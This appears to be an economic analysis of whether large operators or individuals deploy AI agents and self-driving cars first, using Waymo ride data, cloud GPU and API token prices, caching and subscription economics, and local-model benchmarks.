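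The same Stanford group later tested agents in *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026). In OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents, they replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary desktop. Accuracy fell from 96.0 to 62.3 percent on PinchBench, a test of personal-assistant tasks, and from 58.0 to 19.2 percent on GAIA, which requires more reasoning.

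The group blamed much of the drop on the surrounding software, whose prompts, tool descriptions and settings suited the cloud model. After they adapted these to the small model, its score recovered to 88.4 percent on PinchBench but only 41.5 percent on GAIA. Their best local model averaged 80.3 percent across eight benchmarks, against 83.5 percent for Claude. However, that local model is much larger than the small one, and they ran it on machines that cost $3,499 or more.

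*OpenJarvis* reports that local models cut the cost of a query about 800-fold, but that figure excludes hardware. Claude cost an average of $0.009 a query. At 100 queries a day, the savings would take three years to cover the price of a $999 Mac Mini and almost eleven to cover that of the $3,499 machine, even with free electricity. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, puts a cloud subscription at $20 to $200 a month. Replacing one would cover the price of the $3,499 machine in a year and a half to fifteen years.

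The study also measured one part of the set-up cost. The group had a cloud model examine the local agent's failures and propose changes, which they kept only if the agent did better on tasks held back for testing. This cost about $15.60 for each benchmark. Counting only that spending, and again excluding hardware, the local agent was 2.5 times as expensive as the cloud after a week at 100 queries a day and 21 times cheaper after a year. The break-even point is about 1,730 queries, which takes 17 days at 100 a day and nearly six months at ten. As with the hypothetical $5,000, heavier users recover the cost sooner, but this sum is small enough that even a light user can wait to recover it.

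### Agents that people bring and agents that platforms lend

In the NBER chapter, Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers to adopt AI agents first where they already use human agents or large matching platforms, as in property and job search. Many of these tasks are rare. Someone who buys a home once a decade would seldom use an agent for house-hunting, but by the chapter's reasoning is still a likely early user, because the stakes are high and the cost of running an agent depends mostly on how much it is used.

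The chapter distinguishes two kinds of agent by who controls them. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and carries their instructions and data between websites. A "bowling-shoe" agent is provided by the platform where the transaction takes place, as a bowling alley lends shoes. The user's agent is more likely to serve the user's interests, but the user has to set it up and pay for the subscription and computing. The platform's agent needs little set-up and works closely with the platform's data, but it may steer the user toward whatever suits the platform.

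Low set-up costs give platforms an advantage with the people who would take 16 months to recover $5,000. Platforms can also obstruct agents that users bring. Shahidi and colleagues describe platforms using lawsuits, terms of service and technical rules to keep outside agents out, and a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge agents for access. But platforms also have some reason to allow outside agents, which save them computing costs and may reduce their liability.

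The chapter is a forecast from economic theory and is openly speculative in parts. Even if the forecast is right, a personal agent is personal mainly because an individual gives it instructions. The chapter predicts that few consumers will create their own models, and its example of a bring-your-own agent is powered by Anthropic and shops at Walmart and Amazon. *OpenJarvis* reports that OpenClaw and similar programs send nearly every query to models in the cloud.

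### Raskar's decentralized web of agents

Ramesh Raskar, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, hopes for a more thorough decentralization. Walsh reports in *Who will own the AI agent economy?* that Raskar compares today's AI to the era of mainframes, the large central computers that organisations used before individuals could own computers. As computing gets cheaper, Raskar expects AI to enter its own personal computer era, in which each person might have five or ten agents and every city, car and fridge would have agents too. In one of his examples, a 70-year-old woman in rural India tells her agent she wants to attend a festival, and it buys the train ticket, finds a hotel near a clinic and plans meals that suit her medical condition.

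Raskar leads Project NANDA, which develops shared infrastructure so that agents from different makers can find and trust one another. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small index that points to a fuller description of each agent, with cryptographic proof of what it is and what it can do. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), each record in the index is at most 120 bytes, and companies, governments and individuals can either list their agents there directly or have the index redirect to their own directory. Microsoft's directory, by contrast, automatically registers agents that customers create with two of Microsoft's tools.

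An open index could stop one company from deciding which agents can be found, which would help people who bring their own agents. It does not change where the agents run or what it costs to run them there. A 120-byte record can point to a computer in someone's bedroom or to one of Amazon's data centres.

The history of the personal computer offers Raskar some support. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that computing moved to personal machines when these became efficient enough for their users' needs, without first having to outperform mainframes. Most of those machines sat idle for much of the day, which mattered little once they were cheap. But mainframes came first, and if AI follows the same path, large operators will have been running agents for some time before individuals own the capacity behind theirs. Until then, individuals will have to rent it. Raskar is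 not confident that they will ever own it, and told his audience that nine out of ten paths probably lead to corporate control.

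## What robotaxi prices and fleets show

Suppose the sensors, computers and remote support that let a car drive itself cost $10,000 a year. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year pays 83 cents a mile for them, while a fleet that drives each car 60,000 miles pays 17 cents. Both mileages are realistic, and the fivefold difference in cost per mile illustrates the operator argument. Robotaxis are the clearest test of that argument because their operators have to report rides and miles to regulators.

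### What riders pay

The most detailed fare comparison comes from Obi, a company whose app compares ride prices. Between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026, Obi simulated about 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area. Obi (2026) published the median fares. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* gives the average fares for three of the services, as well as averages from an earlier Obi study. Molla, writing for the news site Sherwood, reported the average for Tesla.

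| Service | Average, April 2025 | Average, winter 2025–26 | Median, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $17.25 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $14.94 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $12.99 |
| Tesla | – | $8.17 | $7.39 |

Simulated requests allow comparisons of services on similar routes at similar times, but they yield quotes for rides that nobody took. The quotes exclude tips, which a human driver may get and a robotaxi doesn't, and can't be used to measure how many people would have accepted each price. The study also ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, when travel patterns are unusual.

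Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31 percent to 13 percent between the two studies, mostly because Uber's average price rose by $1.89, while Waymo's fell by 74 cents. The studies may not be strictly comparable, and a different mix of trips could account for some of the change. The first used nearly 90,000 rides in San Francisco, according to inbusinessPHX's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*, while the second also covered the South Bay, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

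Prices have become harder to compare since then. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) described an invitation-only plan that gives members priority, free cancellations and 10 percent of their spending back as credit. The credit alone covers the subscription once a member spends about $300 a month on rides, or 15 rides at the average fare. In August, *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (Carscoops, 2026) reported that rides with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could cost more than rides with Uber.

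### Why a fare is not a cost

Waymo's cost per ride could be well above or well below Uber's, since a company can charge more or less than a ride costs it. Waymo's premium shows that enough people will pay extra to keep its cars in use, perhaps because they like having the car to themselves. It may also show that cars were scarce. For the operator argument, it shows only that, as of last winter, Waymo was not using any savings from autonomy to undercut human drivers.

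Tesla's low fares are even weaker evidence of low costs. Its Bay Area cars still had a human safety driver aboard, so the fares can't reflect savings on labour. Axios judged that Tesla was probably subsidising rides to establish itself, as Uber and Lyft once did, though its cars also have fewer sensors than Waymo's and may be cheaper to run. Tesla's customers also got worse service, waiting nearly 16 minutes on average, compared with three to six for the other services.

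Company accounts would be better evidence, but Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of several other businesses in a division called Other Bets. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion. At half a million rides a week, Waymo would have provided about 6.5 million in those three months. If it accounted for even a tenth of the division's loss, it lost about $32 a ride, which is more than the average fare.

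The loss doesn't mean that each additional ride loses money, since much of the spending presumably goes on fixed costs, such as developing software and opening new cities. But it does suggest that Waymo relied on outside funding to deploy thousands of cars before the service paid for itself. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion from investors, and in October it borrowed another $5 billion. An operator whose investors are willing to wait for a profit can start years before it reaches the break-even point in the cost formula, whether or not its cars are busy.

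### How busy the cars are

Robotaxis are hard to count because Waymo doesn't regularly publish its fleet size and the companies' filings with the California Public Utilities Commission may leave out vehicle identification numbers. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs* therefore treats the number of identifiers in those filings as a minimum. Recall notices give better counts, because a recall of the driving software covers every car that uses it. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) put the number at 3,067 in December 2025. A June letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), put it at 3,871. By November, according to FutureSearch, it was 4,488.

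The table divides rides by vehicles, using figures from roughly the same date. Its last column again assumes 16 minutes a trip.

| Place and date | Vehicles | Rides per week | Rides per vehicle per day | Hours with a passenger per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, March–April 2026 | 3,791 | 500,000 | about 19 | about 5.1 |
| California, September 2026 | more than 2,100 | 357,000 | at most 24 | at most 6.6 |
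| All cities, November 2026 | 4,488 | more than 500,000 | at least 16 | at least 4.3 |

The spring fleet count comes from another recall report to NHTSA, and the ride count comes from a Waymo statement quoted by EVMagz. For California, the ride count comes from Hubbard, and the vehicle count comes from *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), which reproduces Bloomberg's minimum figures for San Francisco and Los Angeles. Recall counts include cars in the workshop or not yet in service, so the cars carrying passengers on a given day average more rides than the national figures suggest.

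The figure of "more than 500,000" rides a week doesn't establish that Waymo's cars became less busy between spring and November, because the true number could be a good deal higher. FutureSearch estimates that it was between 550,000 and 700,000, or roughly 18 to 22 rides per vehicle per day. It seems clear that Waymo will miss its target of more than a million paid trips a week by the end of the year, which News4JAX (2026) reported in February. FutureSearch considers reaching that target highly improbable.

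Averages also hide large differences between cities. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an investor research report, estimates weekly rides at about 250,000 in San Francisco, 100,000 in Phoenix and 90,000 in Los Angeles. Dividing those estimates by the fleet sizes Herger lists gives at most 30 rides per vehicle per day in San Francisco, 29 in Phoenix and 14 in Los Angeles. The ride estimates and fleet sizes may not be from exactly the same dates. Still, the same company with the same software may keep its cars twice as busy in one city as in another.

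### The miles without a passenger

A robotaxi that drives 60,000 miles a year carries passengers for only part of that distance. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles, or roughly 63,000 a year for each car, but 47.9 percent of those miles were without a passenger. With that share of empty miles, the $10,000 in the opening example costs the fleet 32 cents for each passenger-carrying mile, instead of 17. A private owner is aboard for nearly every mile, so the fleet's advantage falls from about five to one to less than three to one.

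Growth reduced the empty share only at first. Abdelhalim found that only 36 percent of Waymo's miles in California had a passenger in August 2023, the first month of full commercial service. That share rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from the middle of 2025, even though trips had been growing by an average of 15 percent a month. This roughly matches the pooling calculation, in which most of the gain comes from the first users. Human ride-hailing drivers are no more efficient by this measure. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that they drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger.

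The share with a passenger then fell to 52 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Each ride required about 3.9 empty miles, up from 2.8 at the end of 2025. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand over a slow summer, that Waymo may have been sending cars to prepare new areas, or that cars may have been badly placed while freeway service was only partly restored. The first explanation would count most against the operator argument, because it would mean an operator can buy capacity faster than it can fill it.

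Robotaxis also need human help when they drive empty. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters, although far more of the miles were empty in the third. The need for help therefore seems to depend on how far the cars drive, whether or not they carry paying passengers.

Zoox completed 13,386 trips in California in June 2026, about a hundredth of Waymo's number. Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity* puts Zoox's empty share at 56.7 percent. Waymo's was 41.1 percent that quarter. The difference fits the idea that a larger pool of customers keeps cars busier, but this is only one comparison, and Zoox had less reason to avoid empty driving because it was not yet charging for rides in California.

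An operator may also choose to leave cars idle. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5 percent of 3.9 million ride requests in California in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo could probably have kept each car busier by running fewer, but its customers would have waited longer, as Tesla's did.

### Owning a self-driving car

Even with its empty miles, a Waymo car gets far more use than a private one. How much this matters to a private owner depends on what autonomy costs and what the owner's time is worth. Someone who drives 65 minutes a day spends about 395 hours a year driving, so autonomy that costs $10,000 a year would cost about $25 for each hour freed. Many commuters wouldn't pay that, but a well-paid one who could work in the car might. If the equipment and support cost only $1,000 a year, the private owner would pay 8 cents a mile and the fleet 2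 cents, and few people would care about the difference.

People who travel little can save money by riding as passengers. For $10,000, someone could take about 508 Waymo rides at last winter's average fare, or just under ten a week for a year, without buying a car. Owning is cheaper for people who drive everywhere. Even at Tesla's low fare of $1.99 a kilometre, travelling 12,000 miles a year would cost about $38,000, considerably more than most people spend on a car, even after adding $10,000 for autonomy. At current fares, robotaxis are a substitute for taxis and occasional car trips, but they have not made private self-driving cars uneconomic.

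Researchers anticipated parts of this before large fleets existed. *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (Bösch and colleagues, 2018) modelled costs in Switzerland and questioned the common belief that shared fleets would replace private cars. Shared cars need more cleaning, and people who already own a car pay little for each additional trip, so many might keep their own. *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020) doubted that robotaxis in San Francisco could compete on price with owning an ordinary car, partly because of time without paying passengers and the cost of human oversight. Both studies relied on assumptions about technology that hardly anyone had yet sold, so their exact figures matter little now. Their concerns have held up better, since many of Waymo's miles are still driven empty.

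Private owners cannot yet make the choice that these calculations describe. Tesla has about 7 million customer cars on the road, by Sacra's estimate, but their driving system requires supervision. A customer who has to watch the road may find the drive less tiring, but doesn't free up the 395 hours and can't send the car to collect a child from school. Tesla began unsupervised rides in its own robotaxi service in 2026, so fleets did get unsupervised driving before private owners, as the operator argument predicts.

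### Other reasons fleets came first

Besides low utilization, permits may explain why private owners are still waiting. In California, a company needs the CPUC's permission to collect fares for driverless rides, and getting it takes time and staff. When Waymo asked to expand its service, San Diego's transit system and the taxicab committee that advises it protested. Waymo then supplied more information about how it would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during disruptions. The next round of comments brought no protests (CPUC, 2026). The approval came on August 14 and covers 18 counties with 25 million residents, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

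That permit explains Waymo's lead over other fleets better than it explains why fleets are ahead of private cars. The newsletter's title indicates that Waymo had the state's whole market for paid robotaxi rides. Tesla still lacked the approvals for a fully driverless service there, and an analyst quoted by Axios thought the process could last until 2027. But someone who rides alone in their own car collects no fares, so they don't need that permit. They need a car whose maker is willing and legally able to let it drive without supervision.

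Makers have good reason to start with fleets, because a fleet can stay where the software works. According to Sacra, Waymo opens service in a limited area it has already validated, then extends the boundary and moves on to the next city. Waymo operated in 15 American cities by late October. A taxi is still useful if it can only drive within Phoenix, but a private car with that limit would be a poor purchase for anyone who needs to travel to other cities. Fleets would keep this advantage even if private cars were in use all day.

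Maintenance and liability also favour fleets. A fleet's staff can clean the sensors and check the brakes every night, while a private owner may put this off for months. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into closed construction zones, it could restrict freeway driving across the fleet without asking thousands of owners. If a fleet car crashes, there is less dispute over whether its owner neglected it. Some of these tasks cost less per ride when cars are busy, so they are partly tied to utilization. But a maker worried about lawsuits would prefer to keep control of its cars however much people used them.

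The order of events also counts against heavy use as the main cause of deployment. When Waymo started its full commercial service in 2023, its cars drove nearly two-thirds of their California miles without passengers. They became busier after Waymo deployed them. At most, the expectation of heavy use persuaded investors to fund the early years.

Waymo deployed robotaxis before Uber, although Uber already had millions of customers and years of data on where they wanted to go. By the utilization argument, Uber should have been among the first to deploy. But Waymo had developed the technology, and a working driving system was evidently scarcer than demand. In Atlanta and Austin, Uber supplies the app through which people order Waymo's cars, News4JAX reported. Uber's own Lucid robotaxis are not due until 2027.

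If the main obstacles are working software and permission to use it, private cars could catch up with robotaxis quickly once a carmaker has both. Tesla would have more driverless cars than Waymo if it let just one in a thousand of its customers' cars drive unsupervised, though most of those cars would still spend the day parked.

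## What cloud and API prices show

Ironwood, an AI chip that Google designs and rents out, costs $12.00 an hour on demand, $8.40 with a one-year commitment and $5.40 with a three-year commitment, according to the consultancy Redress Compliance. Someone who needs the chip for an hour a day pays the on-demand price of $12.00. A customer who commits for three years and uses the chip 60 percent of the time pays $9.00 per useful hour, because the idle hours also cost $5.40 each.

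The light user therefore pays a third more than the busy one. In the hypothetical example, where both owned their machines, the light user paid eleven times as much. The one-third gap delays the light user by about five months if prices halve every year, or about 15 months if they fall by 20 percent a year.

### On-demand, reserved and interruptible chips

Cloud companies sell chip time in three main ways. On-demand customers start and stop when they like and pay only for the time in between. Customers with reservations pay for a fixed period, whether or not they use the chips. Interruptible capacity, also called spot or preemptible, costs much less, but the cloud company can take it back at short notice. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, sells its excess capacity this way to raise utilization, according to Blockspace's *CoreWeave launches flexible capacity tiers for AI workloads*.

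The table compares hourly prices for an Nvidia B200, a common data-centre chip. The prices come from CoreWeave's price lists, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* from AWS (Amazon's cloud division), Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* and Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*.

| Offer | Price per B200-hour | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, on demand | $14.38 | None |
| AWS, capacity block | $12.36 | Book ahead and pay up front |
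| Google, calendar mode | $11.28 | Book ahead and pay for the whole period |
| Nebius, on demand | $8.50 | None |
| Google, flex-start | $8.06 | Wait until chips are free |
| CoreWeave, spot | $5.01 | Accept interruptions |
| Nebius, preemptible | from $0.99 | Accept interruptions |

CoreWeave's prices are from December 2026. Amazon's and Google's are from August and September, and both companies planned to revise them in the autumn. The machines also differ somewhat in memory and networking.

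A customer who chooses Nebius over CoreWeave saves 41 percent without making a commitment, which is more than Google's discount for a one-year commitment to an Ironwood chip. Google also charges customers 40 percent more to book B200s for guaranteed dates than to wait for a free slot.

Interruptions waste some of the hours a customer pays for, since the agent has to restart and repeat whatever it had not saved. If the spot discount is s and the customer wastes a share w of the hours, each useful hour costs (1 − s)/(1 − w) times the on-demand price, so spot capacity is cheaper whenever w is less than s. At CoreWeave's 65 percent discount, a customer could waste more than half the hours and still save money. A student's coding agent that saves its work every few minutes would waste far less than that. A company that has promised its own customers an answer within seconds can't rely on spot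 capacity, however heavily it uses its agents.

### When a reservation pays

Let P be the on-demand price per hour, d the discount for a reservation and u the share of the reserved hours that the customer uses. Over H hours, renting on demand costs PuH and the reservation costs (1 − d)PH. The reservation is cheaper when:

u > 1 − d

A 40 percent discount therefore saves money only if the customer uses the chip more than 60 percent of the time. The Ironwood discounts are 30 percent for a one-year commitment and 55 percent for three years, so the break-even points are 70 and 45 percent use, or about 17 and 11 hours a day. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists similar discounts on older Nvidia chips, about 37 and 55 percent.

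Few individuals run an agent for 11 hours a day, every day, for three years, so the discount for reserving chips, which is the clearest reward for utilization in the price lists, goes mainly to operators. But a customer who needs many chips should apply the 11-hour threshold to each additional chip rather than to the average. Suppose a company needs 100 Ironwood chips for eight hours a day and 20 for the other sixteen. Its average utilization on 100 chips would be 47 percent, and reserving them all for three years would cost $12,960 a day, slightly less than the $13,440 for renting everything on demand. It would cost only $10,272 a day, or $9.17 per useful hour, to reserve the 20 chips that are always busy and rent the other 80 on demand for the eight hours they are needed. An operator with a thousand employees may therefore pay the same on-demand rate as a student for much of its work.

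The rule also depends on the on-demand price staying the same. In June 2025, Amazon cut its on-demand price for machines with Nvidia's older H100 chip by up to 45 percent, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). The lower rates also applied to savings plans bought after June 4, but not to older plans. After a 45 percent cut, a customer who had just committed at 40 percent below the old price would have been paying more than the new on-demand rate, even if they used the chips all day.

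Prices then began to rise. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that AWS raised prices for machines with H200 chips by about 15 percent in January 2026, and Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported a second increase in July. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed a B200 at $8.60 an hour on demand in December 2025, and the price has since risen 67 percent. A customer who locked in $8.60 a year ago, even without a discount, now pays 40 percent less than a new on-demand customer.

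A reservation is therefore partly a bet on future prices. Over three years, one Ironwood chip at $5.40 an hour costs about $142,000. A large operator can more easily survive a bad bet of that size, or spread its commitments over several dates, than a person or a small firm can.

### API discounts for patience and repetition

Most individuals never rent chips but pay for tokens, directly or through a subscription, and the listed price per token does not depend on how many they buy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list put GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement gives the same prices for Fable 5.2. Prices vary mostly with how soon the customer needs an answer and how much of the text the model has already processed.

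| Offer | Price compared with standard | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, OpenAI and Anthropic | 50% lower | Submits requests and collects the answers later |
| OpenAI background request | 30% or 40% lower | Waits up to two or eight hours |
| Cached input, GPT-6.2 Astra | 95% lower for that input | Sends the same text again soon |
| OpenAI Fast mode | Twice as high | Pays for speed |
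| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6.2 Astra | Three times as high, six times from March 2027 | Pays for more speed |
| Anthropic volume discount | Unpublished | Buys a lot and negotiates |

Individuals can often wait longer for results than businesses can. Someone who wants ten years of family emails sorted can wait until morning. But a batch discount suits a set of separate questions better than an agent, which can't choose its second step until it has seen the result of its first. A 50-step task would take weeks if each step went into an overnight batch. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the discount doesn't apply to agents the company hosts, because their sessions are interactive.

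The discount for repeated text is worth more for agents because an agent usually sends the model its entire history at every step, including its instructions, the files it has read and its earlier actions. With caching, the provider keeps the results of earlier processing instead of reprocessing the whole history each time, and charges mainly for the new text.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, adds 2,000 tokens after each of 50 steps, and resends everything so far at every step. It sends 3.45 million tokens in total, but only 118,000 of them are new. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price, the input would cost $27.60. With caching, the customer pays $10 per million tokens to store each new token for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to reuse it, so the input costs about $2.51. If the agent also writes 500 tokens at each step, the output adds a dollar. Caching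 therefore cuts the total from $28.60 to about $3.50, and even a small customer, such as a student, gets that saving from the first task of the month.

Heavy use helps keep text in the cache. A company whose customer-service agent starts every conversation with the same 100,000-token manual pays 4 cents each time to reuse it, provided customers call often enough to keep it cached. A person who consults the same manual once a day pays 80 cents each time. The company's price is 20 times lower, but the company saves only 76 cents per conversation.

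Operators have two better ways to profit from volume. They can buy reserved throughput from cloud companies, which guarantees a number of tokens a minute for a fixed fee. The reservation rule applies to this throughput as it does to chips. They can also negotiate. Anthropic offers volume discounts case by case, and Google Cloud notes that its listed prices exclude terms agreed privately with large customers. The discounts that most favour operators are therefore private, and the gap between what a bank and a student pay is wider than the listed prices suggest.

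### What customers pay while an agent waits

Anthropic charges 8 cents for each hour a hosted agent is running, on top of the tokens. Time spent waiting for a message or for the user's approval is free. In the company's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 70 cents in all. An hour with more steps and longer files could easily cost several dollars, still far below the $20 wage in the hypothetical example. A light user whose task resembles that one has no reason to wait for computing to get cheaper. The remaining cost is mostly set-up and checking.

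Voice agents are an exception. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its GPT-Live models when they are active and 2 cents a minute on standby. A customer who kept one available all day and talked to it for an hour would pay $30.60 for that hour. One who talked to it for 60 percent of the day would pay $3.80 per hour of talk. This is an example of the operator argument, since the light user pays about eight times as much per hour of talk as the heavy user. The light user can avoid this by closing the session, but then the agent can't answer calls.

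### How one chip serves many requests

Providers can sell tokens so cheaply because many requests share each reading of the model's parameters. For parameters of pN bytes, b requests at once and memory that delivers B bytes a second, the earlier formula gave a chip time of pN/(Bb) per token. It left out the stored notes that each request has on its own text, which the chip must read separately. If those notes take up K bytes per request, the chip time per token is:

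(pN/b + K)/B

The first term shrinks as more requests share the reading. The second does not.

A hypothetical chip rents for $9 an hour and reads 5,000 gigabytes a second. It holds a 100-gigabyte model and one gigabyte of notes for each request.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $50.50 |
| 10 | 45 | $5.50 |
| 50 | 33 | $1.50 |

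Someone who rents this chip for a single agent pays 34 times as much per token as a provider serving 50 customers on it, even though both keep the chip running every minute. Most of the saving comes from the first ten requests, just as most of the saving in the pooling calculation came from the first hundred users.

The table also helps explain the API price lists. Serving customers at 45 tokens a second instead of 33 means the provider can serve only ten people instead of 50, so a modest gain in speed raises the cost per person sharply. Customers who can wait let the provider run their requests at quiet times. Reusing cached text saves the work of processing it again, but the notes still take up memory, which matters for agents with long histories. If each request's notes grow to ten gigabytes and the chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, only eight requests fit beside the model, and the cost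 rises from $1.50 to $11.25 per million tokens.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published figures for its own online service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in late February 2025, the service used an average of 227 machines, and 278 at the peak, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. It processed 608 billion input tokens, 56 percent of which were already cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the machines cost $87,072 for the day. If DeepSeek had sold every token at the list price of its R1 model, it would have taken in $562,027, about six and a half times that cost. It took in far less because its website and app were free, it charged less for its other model, and it gave discounts at night.

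DeepSeek also used its chips outside peak hours, moving them from customers' requests to research and training when demand fell at night. A company that both develops and serves models can use its idle chips this way without finding more customers, which a firm that only rents out chips cannot do.

The disclosure shows how large a provider has to be to run such a model efficiently. DeepSeek's models consist of many specialised parts, and each token uses only a few of them, so keeping every part busy takes a great many simultaneous requests. DeepSeek spread the models over groups of 32 chips for reading input and 144 for writing output. At CoreWeave's current on-demand price for the H100, which is closely related to the H800, one group of each kind would cost about $1,400 an hour. Individuals would not rent that much hardware for a personal agent, but they could buy a few cents' worth of tokens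 from a provider that runs it.

DeepSeek's ratio of price to cost in early 2025 is a poor guide to anyone's margin today, although the reasons for sharing a chip are the same. CoreWeave's on-demand rate for the H100 is $8.07 per chip-hour. At that rate, DeepSeek's day would have cost about $351,000 instead of $87,000, which would have removed over half of the theoretical profit. The discount on repeated input has also risen, from about 75 percent then to 95 percent or more now on the leading models, presumably in part because agents repeat so much of their input.

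### When a flat subscription rewards the heaviest users

A customer on a subscription with no usage charge pays the same whether the agent works for an hour a month or every night, so the heaviest users pay the least per hour.

Suppose a provider charges $200 a month for a plan, and spends $40 a month serving a light user and $1,000 serving someone who runs agents heavily. If h is the share of heavy users, the average cost per user is 40(1 − h) + 1,000h, so the plan breaks even when h is one sixth and loses money above that. Until the provider reacts, an individual with a lot of work can get $1,000 worth of computing for $200, a bigger discount than a three-year commitment to an Ironwood chip offers.

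Light users subsidize heavy users, and they can leave. When ten of 100 subscribers are heavy users, the provider takes in $20,000 and spends $13,600. If half of the light users leave because they could buy their tokens for less through the API, 55 subscribers remain, and the plan brings in $11,000 but costs $11,800 to provide. If heavy users cost $20,000 each, the plan loses money once they make up more than one subscriber in 125.

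An agent that runs overnight can use up a subscription allowance that the provider sized for a person typing. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions and mentioned a customer who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. In April 2026, it stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, so their users had to pay for that usage separately.

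Metering has increased with newer models. According to the software company Apidog, Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks in June 2026 and planned to charge subscribers the API's token rates afterward. But by the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic again listed its top model as available on its subscription plans. Yotta Labs (2026) reported that several ChatGPT plans have a weekly or monthly cap on messages to OpenAI's best model. OpenAI also sets token rates for agent work in ChatGPT and Codex, including automations and tasks that one agent delegates to others.

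These changes hurt individuals with a lot of work for their agents, who were among the earliest to run them around the clock. The changes may help light users, who no longer have to subsidise heavy ones. Operators that already paid by the token or owned their chips lose nothing. Hobbyists now have less opportunity to run agents more cheaply than companies do, but they face roughly the same listed prices.

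### Getting chips when they are scarce

A price list is useful only to customers who can get the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a large group of chips in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. Redress Compliance advises Google's customers to settle the delivery date before they discuss the rate, because a 55 percent discount is worth little on chips that arrive in the third quarter of next year. CoreWeave publishes no hourly price for the GB300, one of Nvidia's newer systems, and asks customers to contact its sales team.

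Large buyers deal with the shortage by reserving capacity years ahead. In April 2026, Meta agreed to buy about $21 billion of capacity from CoreWeave through December 2032, according to the cost-management company CloudZero. That is about $260 million a month. An individual can't sign such a contract, and the chips Meta has reserved aren't available for hourly rental.

But people who buy tokens have been better off than people who rent chips. While CoreWeave's on-demand price for a B200 rose by two thirds, Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The providers presumably had long contracts of their own, more efficient models, or both. The new models may need more or fewer tokens for the same task, so the price of a finished task may not have fallen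 by a fifth.

Providers can ration tokens without changing the price. Anthropic sorts API customers into tiers. New customers get the lowest limits, and large companies can negotiate custom ones. A person running one agent may never reach even the lowest limit, but a small firm that wants to start 500 agents at once probably will. The firm may then have to wait while a bank with a negotiated contract goes ahead at the same price per token.

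## Who runs autonomous agents today

Prices show who can afford an autonomous agent, but not who uses one. An operator can also be first in at least three ways: by adopting agents earliest, by having them do the most work, or by leaving them alone for longest on a single task. For example, a hobbyist who installs a personal agent in November would be first by date. A bank that starts 5,000 agents the following March, but has its staff confirm every payment, would be first by volume. A scientist who lets one agent work overnight in May would be first by autonomy.

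The argument that heavily used operators will deploy agents first predicts when agents become worth their cost to different users, so it is about the earliest adopters. A regulator may care more about how many agents are running and how autonomous they are, since a bank's 5,000 agents can do more damage than a hobbyist's single agent.

### Early users of personal agents

Fleets had driverless cars before private owners did, but individuals were early users of personal software agents. OpenClaw, the personal-agent program that the Stanford group tested with small models, came out in November 2025. It is open-source, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August 2026. Starring a project is more like bookmarking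 it than installing it, so this figure shows wide interest but doesn't count users.

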